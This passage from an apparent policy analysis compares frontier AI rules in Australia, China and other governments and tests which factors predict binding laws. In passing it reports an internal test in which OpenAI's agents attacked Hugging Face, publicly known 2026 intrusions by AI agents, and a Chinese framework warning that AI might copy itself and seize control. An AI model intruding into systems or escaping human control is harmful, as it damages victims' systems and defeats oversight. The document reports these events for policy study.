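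Albanese's government says its duties are meant to build trust and attract investment, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic gave this some support in October, when they told the Australian parliament that they would welcome compulsory reporting of incidents caused by their agents and admitted that disclosure was currently voluntary. But Australia had already refused to exempt model training from copyright law. That refusal probably costs the companies more than incident reports would, so they may not welcome Australia's rules as a whole.

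### China: strict rules for other harms

China regulates AI more closely than the United States does. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service is open to the public and could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, decides whether a chatbot may be released to the public. This approval is closer to a licence than anything in SB 53 or the EU's AI Act. The regulator had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025.

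The assessment mainly covers a model's output. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, false information and violations of privacy. Testers must have at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those they sample. A model capable of breaking into a company's servers could still pass this test.

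Other rules deal with deception and emotional dependence. Since September 2025, companies have had to put visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden labels in the files. Rules on human-like services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026. Regulators' December 2025 draft of these rules required providers to watch for emotional dependence and to have a person take over if a user talked about suicide.

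The Interim Measures state that development and security are equally important, and concern for development influenced their drafting. The April 2023 draft covered research and development, but after criticism from industry and academics, the final version exempted work on models that a company does not offer to the public in China. The rules would therefore not apply if a Chinese developer ran an internal test like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, although laws against hacking still might.

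China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, warns that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from people, but the framework is only guidance. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, directs the state to strengthen its monitoring of AI risks but gives developers no specific duty to prevent catastrophes. The State Council included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but not 2025. No published national rule appears to require a Chinese developer to assess whether its model could help build a biological weapon or evade human control.

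Despite that gap, the state has some control over developers. Officials can order a service to correct its faults or suspend it, and they can pressure companies privately. A filter that refuses questions about explosives also prevents some misuse, whatever its main purpose. While this system was in force, Chinese developers trailed American ones by about seven months on average. This is some evidence that requiring approval before release need not cripple an industry, although companies can keep training new models while they wait.

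### What best predicts a binding law?

The table adds these five governments to the ones described earlier. It counts the three American states as one case because New York largely copied California and Illinois built on the same model. "Incident" means a serious, publicly known intrusion by AI agents or with AI's help.

| Government | Hosts a leading developer | Incident by December 2026 | Binding duties on catastrophic risk |
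|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Yes | Yes, after California's law | Yes |
| US federal government | Yes | Yes | No |
| European Union | Mistral, behind the leaders | Yes, after the law | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind | Yes, attackers unknown | No |
| South Korea | None above its own threshold | None widely reported | Yes, with fines suspended |
| Japan | No | None widely reported | No |
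| Canada | Cohere, behind the leaders | None widely reported | No |
| Australia | No | Yes | Bill planned for 2027 |
| China | Yes | None widely reported | No, but strict rules on content |

Whether a government hosts a leading developer does little to predict whether it passes a frontier AI law. California has both the companies and a law, while the US federal government, the UK and China have companies but no such law. South Korea legislated with no company of its own above the threshold. The wish to attract developers doesn't explain the difference either, because all nine governments share it. The strength of that wish might be a better predictor, but nobody has a reliable way to measure it.

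The EU, South Korea and California all legislated before the intrusions of 2026, so incidents do not explain the existing laws. They may be a better predictor of changes in policy, and Australia is the best example. Its government reversed its position between December 2025 and November 2026, although the country gained no frontier developer and still wanted investment. But the rest of the world also became more worried in those months, and ministers had promised standards before they heard of the breach. The United States and Britain also suffered incidents, but neither passed a national frontier law.

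Timing may matter as much as any of these factors. The EU and South Korea included their frontier AI duties in broad AI laws that they were passing for other reasons. Canada's was the same kind of bill, and it might have become law if the parliamentary session had lasted longer.

Nine cases are too few to choose between these explanations. Three of the nine governments have binding duties. If some characteristic unrelated to AI policy also belonged to three of the nine, at least two of the three with binding duties would have it about 23 per cent of the time. Someone who tried three such characteristics would have a slightly better than even chance of finding one that fitted that well by luck. Governments also copy one another, so the nine cases are not independent, and several entries in the table are matters of judgement. For example, counting Mistral as a leading developer would raise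 the number of governments with binding duties that host one from one to two.
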